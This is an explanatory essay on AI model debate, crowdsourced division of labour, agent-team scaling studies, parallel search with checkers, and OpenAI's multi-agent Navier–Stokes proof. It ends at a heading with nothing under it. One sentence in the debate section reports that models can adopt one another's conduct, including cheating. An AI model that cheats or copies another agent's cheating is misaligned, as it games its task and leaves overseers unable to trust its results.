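AI models can debate much like a Delphi panel. Each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then revises its own answer. After one or more rounds of revision, the team takes the most common answer. Early studies with a few models reported better answers after debate, but they did not establish whether the models had learned from one another or just benefited from a second attempt.

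Bertalanič and Fortuna separated these explanations in teams of up to 30 models. Every model answered once alone and then revised twice. In debating teams, models read their teammates' answers. In one control condition, each model reread its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a teammate. In another, models read answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers measured how varied the final answers were. Their measure is 1 if all the models agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and they treat it as a rough count of independent members. The table shows the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

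| | Exam questions, four options | Arithmetic problems | Graduate science questions, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer diversity after debate | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| After rereading own answer | 1.21 | 6.10 | 1.29 |
| After reading irrelevant answers | 1.37 | 6.44 | 1.76 |
| Team accuracy after debate | 57.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| Team accuracy after rereading own answer | 58.7% | 28.2% | 31.3% |

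By this measure, thirty debating models counted as only one or two independent members. But the measure could never exceed 4 on the four-option questions, and a low score would not matter if the models had all agreed on the right answer. Accuracy is therefore the more important comparison, and debate improved it no more than rereading did. On the arithmetic problems, teams that reread their own answers rose from 10 to 28 per cent correct, so most of the benefit of debate came from reconsidering the answers.

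Debating models corrected one another's mistakes. In teams of ten doing arithmetic, changes from a wrong answer to a right one were about 18 times as common as the reverse. But models that reread alone made similar gains with much less computation, because a model in a large debate has to read dozens of answers.

Debate also made agreement a poor guide to accuracy. On the graduate science questions, all 30 models gave the same wrong answer 48 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 35 per cent after rereading and 11 per cent after reading irrelevant answers. Models can also adopt one another's conduct, including cheating.

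Copies of one model have little to discuss when they already agree, and on the exam questions their answers had an agreement score of about 0.97 out of 1 before the debate began. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also tested mixed teams from three model families: Qwen, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Ministral. In debating teams of 30, mixing raised the diversity score modestly, from 1.12 to 1.34 on the exam questions, from 1.79 to 2.25 on arithmetic and from 1.15 to 1.27 on science. Unmixed teams that read irrelevant answers instead of debating gave more varied answers than the mixed debating teams on all three kinds of question, though only barely on the exam questions. Adding more models from the same three families to a debate would bring little extra diversity.

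The full experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. More limited tests of a few other models suggest that the problem gets worse as models improve. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger version of the main model, had even less diversity after debate. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, were worth only 1.02 independent members on the exam questions. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite showed the same pattern.

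None of these debating models was among the strongest of 2026. The researchers tested the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro only on its own, so they were extrapolating when they said they expected leading models to gain just as little from debate. That expectation is most plausible for copies of one model that all see the same question and have no tools. Models that search different sources or run different calculations would have new evidence to share, but the experiments did not test such teams.

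## Dividing one problem among many workers

When thirty copies of an AI model debate one question, they mostly repeat one another's work. A group can instead give each member a different part of the problem, and may then finish work that no member could have done alone. This takes four steps:

1. Someone splits the problem into parts.
2. Someone assigns each part to a worker.
3. Other workers, or a program, check the results.
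4. Someone puts the accepted parts together.

### Reading old newspapers word by word

Von Ahn's reCAPTCHA automated all four steps. In *Science*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, describe how a scanned page became text:

1. Two text-recognition programs read the page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious.
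2. The system showed each suspicious word to a web user beside a control word, whose correct reading it already had. It distorted the words differently for each user.
3. If the user typed the control word correctly, the user's reading of the suspicious word counted as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote.
4. The system accepted a reading that had at least 2.5 votes, for example from two people and one program. Otherwise it showed the word to more users.
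5. Software then corrected some predictable typing mistakes.

Two human answers were enough to settle 68 per cent of the suspicious words. The system used a control word to check each worker and a vote to check each answer. It also changed the distortion each time, which made several readers less likely to make the same mistake.

In a test on 50 articles from the *New York Times*, the system got 99.1 per cent of words right, while a standard recognition program got 83.5 per cent. It made 216 errors in 24,080 words. The professional transcripts made for the test originally contained 189 errors, so the crowd roughly matched professionals but did not beat them. Most of the system's errors came from the software that split the pages into words. It sometimes missed a word entirely, and extra readers could not have corrected those omissions.

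Solving a reCAPTCHA took about 13 seconds, no longer than an ordinary security test. In the first year, users solved 1.2 billion of them and deciphered 440 million words, or about 36 seconds of human time per word. Two professionals typing the whole text separately, at 60 words a minute, would have spent about 8 seconds for each suspicious word. The crowd used more than four times as much human time, but its members would have spent that time on a security test anyway. By 2008, users were doing the work of more than 1,500 full-time typists.

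### Find, fix, verify

Editing prose is harder to divide than reading words, because a sentence can have many good versions and votes may not settle on one. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) connected Microsoft Word to paid online workers who could shorten or proofread a writer's text. The researchers estimated that about 30 per cent of the work on such open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much, like the worker who replaced one adjective with ten synonyms.

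The researchers' remedy was a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, it works as follows:

1. **Find:** six to ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. A passage goes forward if at least a fifth of them mark it.
2. **Fix:** three to five workers rewrite that passage and nothing else.
3. **Verify:** three to five new workers vote out rewrites that contain bad grammar or change the meaning.
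4. Software combines the remaining rewrites to reach the length the writer wants.

Separating the first two stages stops workers from choosing only the easiest mistakes to fix, and limiting each rewrite to one passage keeps them from changing the whole paragraph.

On five test texts, the workers cut paragraphs to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 each. The work typically took two minutes, but finding workers took another 18.5. Of 126 rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of those and also 15 good ones, so the ungrammatical share fell only from 29 per cent to 20 per cent.

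Combining the workers' edits also caused errors. In one technical sentence, two workers shortened two matching phrases differently because neither could see the other's work. Each edit was reasonable alone, but the two did not fit together.

The workers did better at proofreading, finding 33 of the 49 errors in the test texts and correcting 29. Word's own checker found only 15, but many of these were errors the workers had missed, so people and software together found 82 per cent. The crowd was expensive for the amount of text. Fixing eight of the nine errors in one 49-word paragraph took 77 workers 48 minutes and cost $4.76. Bernstein and colleagues compared the crowd only with Word's software, not with a competent proofreader, who would be the obvious rival.

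### Limits on speed and reliability

Dividing a job saves time only on the parts that people can do simultaneously. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers split the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s) / N]

Suppose a job would take one person 100 hours, including 10 hours of planning and final assembly that can't be shared. Ten workers would finish in 19 hours, a hundred in 10.9 and a thousand in 10.1. Adding workers can never make the job more than ten times faster, a limit given by Amdahl's law. Halving the planning and assembly time would raise that limit to about twenty times, while adding another thousand workers would save only a few minutes. The law leaves out the time workers spend communicating, which usually grows with their number.

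Reliability falls when each step depends on the one before. If a calculation has 20 such steps and each is 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. By contrast, a mistake in one of 20 unrelated words on a page leaves the other 19 usable. The next table shows how much checking helps, assuming that someone corrects every mistake the checks catch.

| Mistakes caught at each step | Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
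|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| Four-fifths | 99% | 82% |
| Nine-tenths | 99.5% | 90% |

In Soylent, the workers who voted on rewrites caught about half of the ungrammatical ones. If workers make an error in 5 per cent of steps, a check that catches half of the errors would let a 20-step chain succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Having three workers do every step and taking the majority answer would raise that to 86 per cent if they err independently, but would take three times the labour of using one worker per step.

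### Problems that nobody knows how to split

The 450 people who calculated tables in 1938 could produce work beyond their own mathematical ability because a mathematician had already broken the formula into simple steps. It is much less clear whether people who each see a small part of a problem can solve it when nobody has a plan.

Ought, a research non-profit, studied "factored cognition", which means breaking a complex problem into smaller ones repeatedly until each is self-contained. Someone could then answer part of a hard physics problem without seeing the whole problem or even knowing that it was about physics. Ought was interested partly because of a proposal to build capable AI systems from many short pieces of human-like work, which might make the systems easier for people to trust.

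Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for testing the idea. Mosaic made participants divide questions into sub-questions, while Relay let them organise the work however they liked. The relay experiment ran from September to November 2018, according to the forum post *solving math problems by relay*. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to a player who had not seen any of the earlier work.

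The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalls opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read it. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about prime numbers required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest. But somebody had to understand the problem well enough to see that such a test would help. In at least one document, the players decided that some of them should only tidy the notes for later players.

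One of the organisers thinks the experiment is weak evidence about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the players or the software may have caused the poor results. Still, it provides no example of small contributions combining to achieve more than a single capable programmer could. The ten-minute limit was also extreme, and people with an hour each might have done much better.

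Even a good plan can go out of date as work proceeds. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) studied 22 online workers in six teams, each with a fixed workflow for a web development project. The workflows helped people coordinate but often kept them from changing the plan when they needed to. For example, if a designer learns that users don't want a feature but the next worker's instructions still include it, that worker can follow the instructions perfectly and produce something useless. The researchers argue that all sufficiently complex work requires open-ended changes to the plan.

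Larger tasks and more skilled workers can help. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues describe software that assembles paid experts from the internet into a temporary team and manages the handoffs between them. A designer might do all the design work before passing it to a programmer, so each person understands a substantial part of the project. These teams produced design prototypes, courses and animated films in about half the working time of teams that managed themselves.

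In 2017 Melissa Valentine and colleagues extended this approach to "flash organisations", which had roles and a hierarchy like a company's. Members could propose changes to the plan or to the division of labour during the project. The organisations completed open-ended projects in product design, software and game production. No conventional company did the same projects, so it is unknown whether one would have done them better or more cheaply.

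### Teams of AI agents

AI developers have borrowed many of these methods. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to show how developers can link several calls to a language model, with Soylent's text shortening as one example. AI agents cost little to run, and they start work at once, which removes most of Soylent's waiting time. But they still have to pass information to one another, and whatever an agent leaves out of a message is lost to the other agents.

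The most systematic comparison so far comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single agent competed with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents worked without contact and a program joined their outputs together.
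- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked what came back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they reached a consensus.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let agents message one another.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the rates were for two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
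|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Research across websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research, where they beat the single agent by 9 per cent, and on office tasks, by 6 per cent. Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than the single agent. The results for fixing software and command-line tasks are rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

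Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. Making an item in Minecraft does not divide naturally in this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although any of them could have looked up the recipe and inventory instantly. The team used up much of its budget on messages between agents.

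In most teams, every member ran on the same model, so the single agent was in effect the team's best member. The 81 per cent improvement over it on financial analysis is an impressive result on the second test. However, the comparison may have been less even than Kim and colleagues intended. They report matching the computing budgets, but they also report that centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents and only a third as many successes per thousand tokens (the units of text that a model processes). These figures imply that the teams used about three times as many tokens, so some of their advantage on financial analysis may have come from extra computing.

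The workers' capability seemed to matter more than the coordinator's. In web research, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did slightly better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers for all three companies' models. Mixed centralised teams were on average 13 percentage points less successful than teams using only the stronger model.

### How errors spread in agent teams

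Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of what the agents wrote, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. The rise in failed tasks was much smaller. Single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and independent teams 37.0 per cent, so the independent teams failed 1.18 times as often. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the amplification figure did not by itself predict success.

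Independent teams were also an unusually weak design, because the program that combined the agents' outputs did not compare them or take a vote. One agent's mistake could go straight into the final answer. A coordinator could catch some mistakes before they spread, especially when an agent had left out a fact the team needed. But letting agents message one another as well as the coordinator led to more failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred at a rate of 12.4 per cent in these hybrid teams and 1.8 per cent in centralised ones.

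Passing answers through several layers of agents can also make them worse. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse agents that vote on a yes-or-no question and report up a hierarchy. In a simplified version, each manager receives three reports and passes on the majority view. Call the amount by which an agent's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent its edge. When the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by

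γ × [ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ)]

Here γ measures how accurately messages are transmitted, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect transmission, and ρ is the correlation between the three reports' errors. If one message in ten arrives reversed, γ is 0.8. With independent errors, each layer multiplies the edge by 1.2. At a correlation of 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so extra layers don't help, and at higher correlations each layer brings the answer closer to chance.

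Even a multiplier of 1.2 may not justify adding a layer. Each new layer triples the number of agents, so it is worthwhile only if tripling one agent's budget would multiply its edge by less than 1.2. Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations, not on real language models.

### How large a team should be

If every agent can message every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so eight agents have 28 and thirty-two have 496. Kim and colleagues found that single agents needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task, while decentralised teams of three needed about 26. Extending the trend, they predict that a team of ten would need about 157. They argue that once a team exceeds three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning.

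Their own tests of larger teams do not fully match that limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker of two Google models, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best with fewer than seven, and centralised teams improved little beyond five.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found an optimum when they had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question in turn. Small models gained nothing from extra copies. Larger ones often improved at first and then got worse, especially on logical reasoning. The longer conversation could itself have lowered accuracy, so the researchers repeated the test with filler text that kept the total length constant. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B was right 61 per cent of the time with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. But each figure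 rests on 17 questions asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The optimum may be real, but the sample is too small to locate it precisely.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used teams of up to 32 agents to build web applications and report an optimum of about eight. At that size the average agent used the fewest tokens, but this is a poor guide to how many agents to use, because tokens per agent can fall while the total rises. If four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 60,000 each, the larger team uses fewer per agent but 480,000 in total instead of 400,000. In the experiments the total rose with every increase in team size, so the extra agents would have to make the software better or finish it sooner to justify the additional tokens.

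Wu and colleagues took the first part of their title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. They tried Brooks's remedy, a "surgical team" in which specialists work through a coordinator. With 32 agents, this could reduce the main links between agents from 496 to 31. Its software was about as good as that of rival agent systems and cost about as much, but took longer to produce, perhaps because so much work had to pass through one agent.

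Newer models may need teams less often, because a single agent can already do more. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two software benchmarks. The wider evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because the tendency for extra agents to help less when the single agent is strong is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) after allowing for the results coming from only six benchmarks.

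Three models released after those in the main study still did better at web research in teams than alone. GPT-5.2 rose from 45 per cent alone to 48 per cent with the best kind of team, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36 to 50, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. GPT-5.2, the strongest alone, gained least, as expected from the threshold. However, Kim and colleagues' formula, which they had fitted to older models, predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, and in each case centralised or decentralised teams did better.

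These tests did not measure a new optimum team size, and better models could shift it either way. A stronger agent leaves less for its teammates to add, but agents that write clearer messages and keep track of longer conversations could work in larger teams. The optimum also depends on how much the agents need to communicate. The limits of three to eight agents come from teams whose members shared a conversation or had to fit their work together. By contrast, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical proof, which a computer could check.

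## Searching in parallel when answers can be checked

A majority vote fails when most members of a group are wrong. A search can still succeed if there is a checker, meaning a person, program or test that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Only one member then needs to find a correct answer. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant but might need years to recover them from their product.

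Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The share of problems on which at least one attempt succeeds is known as coverage. The table shows how it grows.

| Attempts | Each succeeds 1 time in 1,000 | Each succeeds 1 time in 10,000 | Half the problems are out of reach, and each attempt at the rest succeeds 1 time in 1,000 |
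|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 50% |

A group of 10,000 members who are each right one time in 1,000 will almost always succeed if a checker can pick out a correct answer, but a majority vote among them would practically never be right.

When p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on k times p, so a group with ten times as many members can do about as well even if each member is a tenth as likely to succeed. But adding members doesn't help when p is zero. If half the problems need an idea that no member would ever have, coverage cannot exceed 50 per cent.

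Real problems vary in difficulty, which slows the growth of coverage. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an AI model up to 250 attempts to fix each of a set of real software bugs, and used automated tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed virtually all of them. With 250 attempts, the model still beat the best system of the time, which fixed 43 per cent with one.

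The checker has to be far more reliable than the members. Suppose 10,000 attempts include 10 right answers, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. It will accept 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only 9 per cent of accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. To raise it to 91 per cent, the checker must accept only one in 10,000 wrong answers.

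With a perfect checker, a group whose members work separately does as well on each problem as the member who did best on it. The group can do better than that only if its members build on one another's work.

### Solvers that get stuck in different places

Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known mathematical model of such a group in 2004. (Page also popularised the diversity prediction theorem, which is about averages.) The model has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value between 0 and 1. A solver is a rule that starts from any solution and returns the one at which it gets stuck. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* sets out everything the theorem assumes, which comes to this:

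1. All solvers value the solutions in the same way.
2. Exactly one solution is the best, and no two have the same value.
3. A solver never returns a worse solution than the one it started from.
4. Running a solver again from where it got stuck changes nothing.
5. Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
6. From every solution except the best, at least one solver can make an improvement.
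7. One solver has the highest average result over all starting points, with no ties.
8. Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none can improve the solution.
9. There are unlimited copies of each solver, and a random draw can pick any of them.

Under the theorem, there are then, with probability one, a group size N₁ and a larger pool size N for which N₁ solvers drawn at random do better as a group than the N₁ individually best solvers in a random pool of N. Hong and Page summarised this as "diversity trumps ability".

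*Fatal errors* gives an example with four solutions and three solvers.

| Starting solution | Its value | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Solver 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best on average, but from *a* it gets stuck at *b*. Solver 2 can then move from *b* to *c*, and solver 1 from *c* to *d*, so together they reach *d* from every starting point. Any number of copies of solver 1 would still average only 0.75, because each copy gets stuck in the same places. If the pool is large enough, the ten best solvers are all copies of solver 1. A group of ten drawn at random will usually beat them, because it includes both solver 1 and solver 2 about 97 per cent of the time.

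No solver can get from *a* to *d* alone, so the pair does better from *a* than either member, even one chosen in hindsight. Members working separately could never outperform the better of the two in this way.

### What survives the criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. Hong and Page had not required every solution to have a different value, so solvers could move back and forth between two equally good solutions and never reach the best one. With that requirement added, the conclusion that the whole group beats one solver follows directly from the assumptions that any one solver sometimes fails and that all of them together never do.

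The random draws add little to this. Thompson illustrates them with a die that picks among six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six, and ten thousand will almost certainly pick the best one at least 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of the same solver. Thompson points out that this has no bearing on hiring, because an employer cannot draw 50 people from six applicants.

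Page replied in the same journal the next year, defending the theorem as a proper use of mathematics. The 2004 paper had presented it as giving conditions under which diverse groups do better, and such a theorem can be useful even if its proof is easy. But Page had also written in a book that employers who pick 200 people from thousands should keep the theorem in mind, and the theorem doesn't support that advice.

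Hong and Page's computer simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions, so it is separate evidence. It places 2,000 random values around a circle. Each solver has a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, and moves forward whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, ten picked at random did better as a group than the ten best. Thompson got the same result but attributed it to randomness instead of diversity. Groups Thompson chose to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

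The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019, arguing that it depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page compared lists position by position, so they counted the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both contain the same steps. Thompson's most "diverse" groups were diverse only by this poor measure. The solvers that Thompson printed from one run suggest that it is better to count the different step sizes in a group. The ten best solvers used only 10 of the 20 step sizes between them, while the random ten used 19. A group gets stuck only at a point that is higher than every point its steps can reach. Among random values, a point is higher than 10 others one time in 11, but higher than 19 others only one time in 20. The random group can therefore get stuck at fewer points and tends to finish at higher values.

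*Fatal errors* adds that the theorem's assumptions imply that a large enough random group always finds the best solution and that its members always agree on it, which is much less believable than the theorem's conclusion. The assumptions also imply that 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would do no better than one on the Navier–Stokes problem, although real people would divide the work.

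In the four-solution example, solvers 2 and 3 together outperform solver 1 by average value. Starting from *a*, *b* or *c*, they reach *c*, which gives them an average of 0.81 against solver 1's 0.75. The critique therefore goes too far in claiming that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1. Two weaker solvers who get stuck at different solutions can beat the best one, although nothing guarantees that they will.

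The theorem still supports the modest claim that a group gains more from a member who gets stuck in different places than from another copy of its best member, provided members can recognise an improvement and continue from where others got stuck. It doesn't establish how much ability to give up for such a member. Its assumption about copies also fails for AI agents, because a language model can give a different answer each time it tries a problem. Another copy can therefore help, as in the bug-fixing test.

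### Foldit and Polymath

Foldit, a protein-folding game, instantly scores each structure as players change it, using an estimate of the structure's energy. Slower laboratory experiments can later test the best structures. In 2010 Seth Cooper and colleagues reported a comparison between players and Rosetta, a leading program, on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The best players' structures were more accurate than Rosetta's in five cases, about as accurate in three and less accurate in two.

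The game's most famous result, in 2011, concerned an enzyme that a monkey virus needs to reproduce. Researchers had tried for more than a decade to work out its structure. They gave Foldit players three weeks, and one of the players' models was close enough to the true structure for the researchers to solve it from their X-ray data. Three members of one team had built that model in turn, each improving on the previous version, much as the problem-solvers do in Hong and Page's model.

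Three people are a tiny share of Foldit's tens of thousands of players. A large crowd whose answers can be checked is partly a way to find a few exceptional people. Foldit's players beat the best rival systems of around 2010, but they did not stay ahead of software for long. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of most of the proteins in an international test almost as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them.

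Polymath, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started on a blog in early 2009, had no software to check its answers. Gowers invited anyone to help find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if you mark any fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, however small, you must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods.

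The Polymath participants had a proof within six weeks. Twenty-seven people wrote about 800 comments, but a handful of professional mathematicians did most of the work, including Gowers and Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal. Gowers compared the process to driving a car and ordinary research to pushing one. Polymath is therefore better evidence that open collaboration can speed up experts than that a crowd of non-experts can replace them, though no one knows how long Gowers or Tao would have taken alone.

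People also had to check the ideas in Polymath, which limited how large the project could grow. Contributors had to read hundreds of comments, and each new one added to everyone's reading. A thousand extra participants might have overwhelmed the few who could judge their suggestions.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of this burden. Its software checks every step of a proof written in the language, so a mathematician does not have to search thousands of failed attempts for mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

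On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's proof constructs a vortex that develops one. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it as it spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up.

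OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the search:

1. On 1 September staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. They divided the agents into groups, whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down.
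3. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force.
4. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
5. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others.
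6. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text while working on Navier–Stokes. If there were 10,000 agents, each sent about 270 messages and produced about 13 million tokens on average. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century to produce as much text. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

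People chose the problems and decided which versions the agents should try. They saw that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising and moved the agents there. The successful group had also received prompts that combined findings from other groups, though those prompts drew on the agents' own results. The coverage formula doesn't describe this work because the process involved much more than many separate attempts.

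The agents also had years of human research to draw on. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Tao (2026) explains that each large, slow part of the flow amplifies a smaller one until the smaller part takes over, and the process repeats. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with a rough outside force, but the prize problem required a smooth one.

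The checker confirmed that the proof was correct, but two weeks later mathematicians said they weren't learning much from it, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026).

### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had released related results, including a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's, and were preparing a more readable version when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from this work.

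OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour that prompted its effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and recognises that their result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. It maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. It also notes that the two teams' proofs differ significantly.

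The dispute affects how much of the result to credit to the agents. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is useful information because it suggests a solution is within reach. Experts had also become more optimistic on their own. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that mathematicians now widely expected a breakdown with a smooth force to be possible.

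### The number of agents or the quality of the model

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Many mathematicians regard this unforced case as the real problem, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's proof had left open the possibility that a flow breaks down only because something keeps pushing it, and the new proof rules that out.

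Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says experts had expected that the method might work. A computer builds an approximate flow that repeats a pattern at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The 79-page paper comes with a version in Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI, but two mathematicians who knew the subject directed the work, and they have not said how many agents they used. Their success is a reason to doubt that such a proof needs 10,000 agents, though they had two more months of progress in AI and mathematics to build on.

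OpenAI has not published the comparison that would show how much the new model contributed and how much the number of agents did. It would need to give the same problem to 100 agents running the new model and to 10,000 running an older one. One run cannot separate the two effects, because the coverage formula gives the same chance of success for many weak agents as for fewer strong ones. If 10,000 independent agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 63 per cent of the time. A group of 100 agents has the same chance if a better model gives each a 1 in 100 chance.

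Still, the evidence suggests that the better model mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI started the effort because the new model had done so much better than earlier ones on its benchmarks, and nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler equations, another famous problem. OpenAI's agents produced about 170 billion tokens on the other problems, more than on Navier–Stokes, but the company announced no solution to any of the other prize problems. One of those was the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao reports that in November Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove a more general version of it. It is not known how many agents that took, but a better model can solve problems that earlier models had no chance of solving with any number of agents.

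The 10,000 agents probably mattered most for speed. One agent would have needed a century to do the same amount of work, even if it could have kept track of it all.

### Whether more agents bring ability or only speed

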